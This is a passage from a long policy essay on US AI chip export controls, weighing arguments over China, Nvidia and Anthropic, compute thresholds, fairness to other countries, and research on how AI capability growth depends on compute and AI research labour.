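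One reason CNAS gives for restricting exports is that every chip sent to China slows American progress. But if capability gains more from chips than safety does, controls that send more chips to the leading developers will widen the gap between the two unless those developers deliberately slow down.

How much this matters depends on the relative size of the two countries' supplies. Suppose American developers have 60 units of compute and Chinese developers have 15, ten of them from American chips, and both totals triple every year. If the ten units go to the Americans instead, they have 70 and reach each new capability about seven weeks sooner. The Chinese are left with five, a third of what they had, and fall back a year. The American lead grows by almost 14 months, and a delay of only seven weeks would cancel out the acceleration. If the Americans don't delay at all, the controls bring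 dangerous capabilities seven weeks closer. These figures are invented too, and the results hold only if capability depends on compute alone and no chips leak.

The extra chips are unlikely to reach independent safety researchers, who can't outbid the large companies. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, and warned that high prices could shut out academics. Congress approved $30 million to extend through the 2026 fiscal year a programme that gives American researchers computing power. The biggest technology companies planned to invest about $690 billion that year, about 23,000 times as much.

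In the longer run, chipmakers might build fewer factories if they expected to lose Chinese customers, which would slow the growth of supply everywhere. The effect is probably small for now because demand far exceeds production.

### Whether developers would spend the lead

A lead helps safety only if the developers who hold it are willing to slow down, and American developers compete with one another as well as with China. A company with an American rival two months behind it can't pause for nine months without risking its lead, even if China is 18 months behind. Export controls don't reduce this domestic competition. In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and its lead is still growing, so American developers aren't slowing down enough to shrink it.

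Amodei recognises the problem. He wants companies to coordinate, and he wants laws that bind them all, so that no company loses its place by being careful. Within hours of the September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his call to slow down (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has delayed its next large training run. But these steps are voluntary. No law requires other companies to do the same, and any of them could change course if a competitor moved ahead.

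Anthropic's own strategy adds to the pressure. Amodei argues that the company can persuade others to adopt good safety practices more easily if it is the leading developer, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate. He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place.

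If Chinese developers depend on American models, as the AI Futures Project argues, the United States might be able to slow down by more than its measured lead. *America First*, an online essay, raises the same possibility as speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. A high share would strengthen the case for slowing down, but it would also mean that chips only partly explain the lead.

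### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic stands to gain from much of what Amodei proposes. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company is winning the race it wants to slow, is preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. An opinion writer in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of using export controls to justify wider regulation that would entrench its position. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing notes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

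The chip shortage gives the company another interest in export controls. In 2026 it limited how much customers could use its Claude models at busy times because it lacked computing power, and chips that don't go to China may go to the data centres it rents.

None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake. Feith's testimony and the complaints of Chinese executives give some support to the claim that chips decide the lead. The claim that companies will use the lead for safety has much less support, since it depends largely on the companies' own promises. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. His most prominent opponent on China, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, also has a commercial interest, because Nvidia sells chips.

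### How China might respond

Under the plan, the United States would ask China to cooperate on safety while trying to hold it back. China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

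Bauschard worries that a large lead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development while they still could. He also objects that Amodei never defines the lead. The United States could have the best model while China has more robots and factories, and it is unclear which would decide a war. Without a definition, it is also hard to know how long the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

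Anthropic takes the opposite view of China's incentives and believes that productive talks are most likely if America has a large lead. The two countries have cooperated in limited ways despite the controls. In September the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But China gives up very little by agreeing to a hotline, while agreeing to a joint slowdown could leave it permanently behind.

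In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade to win an agreement that slows both sides. This threat works only if China can expect relief once it agrees. If the threat involved chips, the United States would have to be willing to sell them again and to give up part of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

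## The case for selling chips widely and regulating AI in other ways

Nvidia and some White House officials want American companies to sell AI chips to most of the world and older chips to China. They argue mainly that sales strengthen American industry. Other critics of chip controls care less about who gets the chips, and want laws to cover AI models, their developers and their uses. Some critics add that plentiful chips make AI safer, because more researchers can study it.

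Almost everyone in this debate accepts some limits. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that the United States should always have the best chips and the most chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said in July 2025 that China should not get the best American chips (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Nvidia has also recently accepted more oversight, and will require some companies that rent out its chips to verify who their users are and where they are (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). The dispute over China is therefore mostly about whether it may buy older or weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20 and H200, and how many.

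### Keeping foreign developers on American chips

Huang's argument starts with CUDA, the Nvidia software tools that developers use to program its chips. Moving a program to another maker's chip takes work. By his count, half the world's AI developers are in China, and no country contributes more open models, which anyone can download and run. If Chinese developers build these models on Nvidia chips, the models will run best on Nvidia chips for people who adopt them in India or Africa. If the developers switch to Huawei, the rest of the world will have a reason to buy from Huawei too. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei chips first.

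In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), Huang describes AI as a cake with five layers: power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He wants American companies to compete for every layer, and he thinks export controls sacrifice chipmakers to help companies that build models.

Patel objected that selling good products to China hasn't kept Chinese buyers loyal before. Tesla and Apple sold cars and phones there for years, and Chinese companies now dominate both markets. Huang answered that computing isn't like cars, because few people want to spend the time and money to replace a whole system of hardware and software. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so a rich company with many engineers can switch. A small firm in Kenya may not bother, and small firms abroad are a large part of what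 worries Huang.

But China's government can also influence which chips Chinese companies buy. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the US allowed H20 sales to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* (2025) doubted that China's leaders would let this happen, since they don't want their economy to depend on their main rival. They could steer buyers towards Huawei with security reviews, or with energy-efficiency rules that already technically barred the H20. Huawei was also working on software that would let programs written for CUDA run on its own chips.

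American policy may even have strengthened China's reasons to support Huawei. If Washington allows Nvidia to sell China a better chip each time Huawei matches the last one, then subsidising Huawei helps China get better chips from both companies.

Events have mostly borne out Rhodium's doubts. President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, and within days Sacks said the Chinese were "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says (2)* (2025). The US government granted licences in May, but H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in November, while Huang was briefly out of his job,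 Nvidia's acting chief executive said the company would stop selling the H200 in China.

Huang can fairly reply that the sales came too late. He thinks the earlier controls pushed Chinese developers towards their own chips, and Rhodium agrees that keeping China dependent was arguably workable before the broad US controls of October 2022. So the failure of the H200 shows that dependence is hard to restore once a buyer has reason to fear being cut off. Nobody can test whether China would have stayed dependent without the controls.

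### Holding back a rival chip industry

A related argument is that Nvidia's sales take customers from Huawei, leaving it with less money to improve its chips. Sacks defended the H20 decision on these grounds in Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang used the argument again in December 2026, warning that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market at home. Huang told Fortune (2025) that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero by October 2025. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026) reports that by May 2026 he was saying Chinese chipmakers were "flourishing in our absence" and exporting.

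Supporters of controls reply that Huawei is still far too small to matter much. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which it considered very optimistic. Even then, Huawei's chips would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "Millions". Huawei could have shipped that many and still provide little computing power compared with Nvidia, because Nvidia makes many more chips and each is faster.

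Selling chips to China might not weaken its determination to build its own chip industry. Just as Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China, Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in support for its chipmakers, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that H200 sales help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without ensuring that they keep using American chips in the long term.

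Huang also values the revenue from China, which he says makes up about 40% of the world's technology industry. A large market helps a company cut its costs and pay for research, as Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) explains. But in the present shortage Nvidia can sell the same chips to other customers, so Chinese sales add little to its research budget. The argument will get stronger if the shortage ends, and would be strong if Nvidia had chips it couldn't sell.

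### What the sales could do to safety

None of this shows whether wider sales would make AI safer or more dangerous. Patel pressed Huang on this with the example of Mythos, the Anthropic model that American companies had used to find and repair flaws in their software before the model was released more widely. Patel argued that with more chips, Chinese developers might have built such a model first. They could also have run more copies of it, increasing the danger from automated hacking.

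Huang agreed that it would be bad if a Chinese company found the flaws in American software first, but he thought China already had all the computing power it needed to do so. Its factories have to make less advanced chips because they can't buy EUV machines, but he said China has so much electricity that it can make up for this by using more chips. Patel pointed out that if China has plenty of power and not enough good chips, imported chips would help it most.

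Patel has the stronger argument here. More chips would let China run more copies of a dangerous model, about twice as many for twice the chips, even if it already has enough chips to train one. CNAS (2026) calculated that the January rule would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make that year. China bought few of them, so the policy did little to help Chinese developers or keep them dependent on American chips.

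Huang would rather prevent attacks through talks with China and its researchers. The prospects for those talks depend partly on how controls affect US-China relations. He also called Patel's comparison of chips to enriched uranium "a lousy analogy", and said the same argument could be made about electricity. He's right that chips are much less specialised than uranium, but a government can think they are mostly harmless and still not want to sell hundreds of thousands of them to a military rival.

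The two sides also disagree about what matters. Huang thinks it is good news when a model runs best on American chips. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, replies that whose chip runs a model isn't the important thing. Better figures on Huawei's output won't settle how much market share is worth a higher risk of cyberattack, because that is a question of values. Many American politicians have made up their minds. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the door on advanced chips reaching China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

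### China's objections

The Chinese government objects to the controls as an attack on free trade. In July 2026 Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said that markets and businesses had shaped the world's supply chains and that "arbitrary disruption" served nobody's interest. Liu also told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and science (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

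The warning about disruption has some force. In 2025, after American officials announced that using Huawei's AI chips would violate US export controls, China restricted export licences for rare earths and magnets, threatening production lines around the world. But this also shows that China itself uses export controls to put pressure on other countries. It also interferes with free trade by trying to steer buyers away from Nvidia.

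Supporters of controls can accept that trade has suffered and still think the controls are worthwhile. Some of their reasons have little to do with American power. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* mentions that American chips might aid human rights abuses, which would be a reason to withhold them even from a country that posed no military threat.

### Regulating models and uses instead

Huang told Fortune (2026) that before setting export controls, "you have to be very specific about the risk that you're concerned about". Critics who don't sell chips have a similar complaint. The same thousand chips can be used to recommend videos, model proteins or train a system to break into banks, and a limit on sales restricts all these uses equally. Some harmful systems also need very little compute. For example, a program that unfairly rejects job applicants could run on a laptop.

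Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at the company Cohere, developed this criticism in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The paper concerns laws that require extra scrutiny of a model if its training took more than a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older large ones, and developers can improve a model after training by giving it tools or more time to work on each answer. A fixed threshold can therefore exclude some dangerous models while subjecting harmless ones to extra scrutiny.

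A fixed training-compute threshold goes out of date quickly. MIRI's draft treaty cites a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. Regulators will miss it if they keep the threshold at 10²⁶, but lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ may burden many more developers whose models are harmless.

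Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time and other measures of risk alongside compute, and supporters of thresholds can accept both. They mainly reply that compute is a useful first filter because a regulator can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the finished model. A filter that only decides which models get a closer look doesn't have to measure danger precisely. Compute works less well as the basis for a ban, because wrongly flagging a harmless project would then stop it. Researchers can study how many dangerous models a threshold misses, but deciding how many harmless projects it's acceptable to hold up requires a value judgment.

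Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) applies a similar criticism to chip sales. It argues that American policy treats chips as a permanent chokepoint even though smugglers evade the controls and developers learn to do more with less computing power. Countries also benefit from AI by using it, often with small models that don't need the best chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives one reason for caution about the efficiency argument: developers outside China can also adopt DeepSeek's methods, and will use them to build more powerful models with the chips they have.

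Chatham House still supports control over compute and suggests three layers of rules. Governments could set compute thresholds for training, limit the number and kind of questions people may ask a powerful model, and check the identity of anyone who uses frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it harder to get around all three than any one alone.

The limit on questions works only when a company runs the model on its own computers and can refuse a request. Once somebody has downloaded an open model, no company can refuse their requests, and their supply of chips may be one of the few things a government can still restrict. This is a good reason to keep some control over compute even if one prefers rules on use.

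Rules on models and uses also apply only within a country's borders. An American law can require tests of American models, but it can't make a laboratory in Beijing run them. It can at least bind the company selling the laboratory its chips, though restricting chips is a crude substitute because it may slow a careful developer as much as a careless one. Laws on use mostly take effect after someone has broken them, which may be good enough for fraud but not for an engineered virus.

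Critics also worry that chip controls distract governments from better rules and tend to spread. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo argues that American controls began with a narrow set of technologies and now cover much of the chip industry. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, reports that they have since spread to cloud computing and, in 2026, to some of Anthropic's models. This spread supports Triolo's complaint, but it is evidence against the claim that governments focus on chips and neglect models. Governments can regulate both chips and models. Amodei, for example, wants export controls and mandatory tests of frontier models.

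### Chips for outside researchers

The argument most relevant to the capability–safety gap is that scarce chips leave safety research to the companies whose models need checking. Huang touched on it when he told Patel that researchers need open models to build systems that "can keep AI safe". A university can download an open model and, if it has the chips, study its internals and try to make it misbehave without the developer's permission. It may find a fault that the developer missed or preferred not to publish.

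Research on a single copy of a model may not need many chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, three dozen would cost a little over $1 million, which a large university could afford and a small one probably couldn't. Experiments that involve training cost far more. The $30 million that the American government set aside for researchers' computing would buy 960 H100s at that price, while OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

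Those figures also show why freer sales might not help. A law that lets everyone buy unlimited chips will mostly benefit the companies that can pay the most. Chips also don't give outsiders access to closed models, which are among the most capable. To study those models properly, testers need the developer's cooperation or a law that requires it. Public computing centres for researchers and the access for outside evaluators that Amodei proposes would address these problems more directly than unlimited sales.

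A worldwide limit needn't shut researchers out either, since MIRI's draft treaty would exempt small clusters from monitoring and let people keep using existing models. Production quotas are more worrying because they would raise prices. Whether the extra chips would help outside safety researchers more than careless developers depends partly on how much compute safety research needs.

### Fairness to other countries

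The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, published in January 2025, shows how unequal a worldwide system of controls could be. It sorted countries into three tiers. According to Rhodium Group, the 18 countries in the first tier would have kept unrestricted access to advanced American chips, while countries in the third, such as China, faced an effective ban. Countries in the second tier would have faced caps on chip imports and complicated conditions. European Union members were split between the first and second tiers. Large American cloud companies would also have had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

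The Trump administration scrapped the framework in May 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks had worried that American policy was making chips harder to get even for friendly countries. Their access to chips matters for strategic as well as moral reasons. Rhodium's 2026 report argues that the United States can't match China's scale alone and needs its allies' customers and factories, and allies may be less willing to cooperate if they can't rely on getting chips.

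Supporters of the caps reply that a lightly regulated country could become a haven for careless developers or a route for smuggled chips. That risk is real but varies a great deal between countries and buyers. A hospital that wants 50 chips poses very little risk compared with a new data centre that has 100,000 chips and an unknown tenant.

People who agree completely about the risks could still disagree about what richer countries owe poorer ones. If a limit on chips slightly reduced the chance of a worldwide catastrophe but delayed better medical diagnosis in countries with few doctors, someone who gives priority to the worst off might reject it. Someone else might accept it because the catastrophe would kill poor people too. A third person might object mainly that the handful of countries that make chips would be deciding for everyone else.

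Governments could reduce the conflict by guaranteeing chips for peaceful uses, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology. They could also let poorer countries rent computing power in monitored data centres abroad, which would cost those countries less than building their own. But a country that rents can lose access if the owner's government changes its policy. Chatham House advises middle-sized powers to be wary of this dependence, and they have good reason to be, because American chip policy has changed often since 2022.

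## How much capability growth depends on more chips

Limits on chips can slow the growth of AI capability only to the extent that this growth depends on chips. The extent is hard to measure because developers have bought more chips, hired more researchers and found better methods at the same time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that if compute grows half as fast, capability will also grow half as fast. Its model assumes that chips, not researchers, limit progress. That assumption became harder to defend in 2026 because AI systems took on a growing part of AI research.

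### Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. This length represents task difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it can do.

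*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up, and in November 2026 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had by then reached a horizon of 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025.

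METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the human completion times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

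The tasks are also narrower than AI research as a whole, with clear instructions and answers that testers can check. When METR tried tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI models, its staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even in programming, METR found earlier in the year that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test, according to METR's *Notes*.

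### From more chips to longer tasks

Let Y be the time horizon, C the compute used to train a model, and A the quality of the methods. If A doubles, a developer can get the same result with half the training compute. The horizon depends on the product of the two, which Whitfill and colleagues call effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function. Better methods come from experiments, so the rate at which A improves depends on E, the compute that researchers spend on experiments:

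dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with β and λ greater than zero.

This is a standard equation from the economics of research. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. More experiments speed up progress, but the better the methods already are, the harder it is to improve them by another 1%.

Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate g_E. Methods can improve at a steady rate g_A only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, because otherwise their ratio would keep changing. That requires β × g_A = λ × g_E, or

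g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.

At recent rates of compute growth, progress settles near this rate within months.

Now let ε be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Effective compute grows at the rate of training compute plus the rate of improvement in methods, so the horizon grows at

g_Y = ε × (g_C + (λ/β) × g_E).

If developers keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate g, and

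g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε does stay constant, because compute and the horizon both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025, and under the equation that is possible only if ε was constant too.

The paper puts ε at about 0.45 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With those values, doubling training compute without improving the methods lengthens the horizon by about 37%. Doubling experimental compute as well brings the increase to about 85%, since the extra experiments lead to better methods.

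In the model, chips therefore raise capability in two ways, through final training runs and through experiments. Final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). A rule that limited only the size of final runs would let developers keep improving their methods with the rest of their compute.

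In the earlier formula for capability growth, a·g + k, the model makes k zero in the long run. If compute stopped growing, developers could still run experiments on the chips they had, but each improvement would take longer than the last.

### How strong the evidence is

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes, trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. If ε is constant, a log-log graph of horizon against training compute should show straight lines with the same slope.

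The analysis used 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. A single shared slope gave an R² of 0.906, so it explained about 91% of the variation left after each family and benchmark was given its own starting level. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the ratio of data to model size differed between models. When the compute each model had used was replaced with the least that could have trained it equally well, R² rose to 0.949.

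The fit is good, but the evidence is thin because it covers only two model families. The researchers ran METR's tasks on Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does, and had to infer Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks. Their estimate of how fast methods improve is very uncertain. The central figure is 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% range runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

The test also covers only the link between training compute and the horizon. It can't show that better methods come from experimental compute, because the researchers chose families in which the methods hardly changed. The historical record doesn't settle this either. If capability rose because the companies buying more chips also hired more researchers, the graphs of compute and capability would look much the same. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider their evidence decisive.

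### What slower compute growth would do

The paper applies the model to OpenAI's 2025 projections, in which the company's compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models would first complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows.

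The delays could be longer if each extra unit of compute adds less capability than the one before. The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data may be a sign of this. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, their model fit the data slightly better, and the projected delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

METR's newer figures suggest that all these dates are too late. A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the 27 hours that AI models reached in November 2026. That increase requires 2.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take about 9.5 months, until September 2027. If compute growth halved immediately and the model held, each doubling would take 7.2 months and the full increase about 19 months, until the middle of 2028.

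So halving the growth of compute would delay the arrival of month-long tasks by less than a year. That would be a drastic cut, since a company that had been quadrupling its compute every year could then only double it. The dates are also rough, because if the 27-hour figure is off by a factor of 2.3, month-long tasks would arrive about four months earlier or later at the current pace.

### Whether chips or researchers limit progress

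Taken literally, the model implies that a company could double its research staff and improve its methods no faster. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, and in an appendix they relax it. They replace experimental compute with a mixture of compute and research labour, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

Here α is the weight on labour. An estimate for OpenAI puts it at about 0.67, which makes labour twice as important as compute for improving methods. Halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% before, because training compute also raises capability directly and OpenAI's staff has grown only about 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than its compute. In the example above, month-long tasks would arrive after about 17 months instead of 19.

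That calculation counts only human researchers. AI systems that do research add to L, and their numbers can grow much faster than a company can hire. With the paper's estimates, the horizon grows at about

0.45 × (1.31 × compute growth + 0.64 × labour growth).

The next table applies this formula to four cases. The growth figures are invented, except for the 1.6-fold growth in staff.

| Compute each year | Research labour each year | Horizon doubles every |
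|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 1.6 times as much | 8.6 months |
| 2 times as much | 1.6 times as much | 15 months |
| 4 times as much | 10 times as much | 5.6 months |
| 2 times as much | 10 times as much | 7.7 months |

If AI labour grows tenfold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by only 28%. Progress is still faster than it was with human labour and the full supply of chips. AI labour makes k large because it is a source of capability growth that continues when compute growth slows.

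The formula probably overstates how well labour can replace chips. It implies that enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute, but a thousand AI researchers who share one chip can't test many ideas. They also run on chips, so a limit on compute would reduce the supply of labour.

If better AI supplies enough research labour to build still better AI, progress could accelerate without new chips. Whitfill and colleagues call this a software-only singularity, and they assume in their model that it cannot happen. Whether it can depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. If a 10% improvement in AI makes possible research that improves it by another 5%, the next round adds 2.5%, and the effect dies away. If the first 10% led to a further 12%, each round would be bigger than the one before.

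*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) estimates the strength of this feedback by multiplying the strengths of the links in each loop. Its rough calculation suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

### Whether compute explains the recent acceleration

The compute-only model poorly explains the fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate until 2025. A doubling every 3.6 months is roughly tenfold growth a year, so if the model were right, research compute should have started growing tenfold a year as well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew by a factor of 3 to 4.5 in 2025. The company could also have moved capacity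 from customers to research, but only about half its compute served customers, so moving all of it would have doubled research compute only once.

Better methods explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of capability and found a speed-up in three. The speed-up coincided with the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the training rewards those that succeed. On those three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

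This speed-up can be reconciled with the compute model. Reinforcement learning gave developers a new use for chips, and the compute they used for it could grow much faster than their total compute while it was still a small share of that total. Once it becomes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total, and progress may slow again. The speed-up may also be fairly narrow, since the three measures that show it concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

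Reasoning models can't so easily explain a further speed-up at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there in 2026 and concluded that the company had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, which already included the first reasoning models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

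Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. The result also depends on whose models are counted, and the acceleration was only 1.4-fold when METR included all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its progress since, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

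Anthropic's estimate was similar but less certain. In August it told the public that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below twofold in a private version of the same report, and added that a speedup above twofold was plausible.

If METR is right, extra labour can speed up progress a good deal without compute growth speeding up to match. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes this as evidence against some economists' view that if only one input to research speeds up, the other holds progress back almost completely. It is also evidence against the compute-only model. But the 80% figure is a guess, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

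### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents at the company were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human researcher. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day to run them. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

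None of these figures measures progress directly. OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, which would have led to more experiments even without the agents. People still chose which ideas to pursue and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's figures have the same problem. Its staff reported adding eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa, a METR researcher, inferred from this that coding agents had probably made each researcher more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagreed with his argument. If coding is only part of the job, an eightfold rise in code can mean a much smaller rise in research, and nobody may have bothered to write some of the extra code before.

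OpenAI also reports that in August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers quickly used the freed chips for experiments on other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. The substitute experiments may have been less valuable, since researchers hadn't chosen to run them first, so the figures don't show how much a smaller supply of chips would have slowed progress.

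The evidence from both companies suggests that chips still drive much of the growth in capability but no longer determine its pace alone. A limit on compute would therefore slow capability growth by less than the proportional model predicts, at least for now, though its effect could increase later. As AI makes ideas and code easier to produce, the experiments needed to test them become scarcer by comparison, and OpenAI expects that compute may then matter more. Davidson also finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will hold back research later. He adds that some better methods may emerge only in larger training runs, which no amount of research labour could replace.

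## Whether safety work gains as much from more chips

Limiting chips narrows the gap only if safety work gains clearly less from them than capability research does. Safety researchers use computing power to experiment on large models, monitor models in use, and run AI systems that do safety research. In each case, a shortage of people, time or good measurements may hold the work back more than a shortage of chips does.

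### Experiments on large models

A lack of chips limits safety research outside the big companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* explains that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models, which many researchers outside industry can't afford to run. The center, an American nonprofit, offers them free use of 80 Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100.

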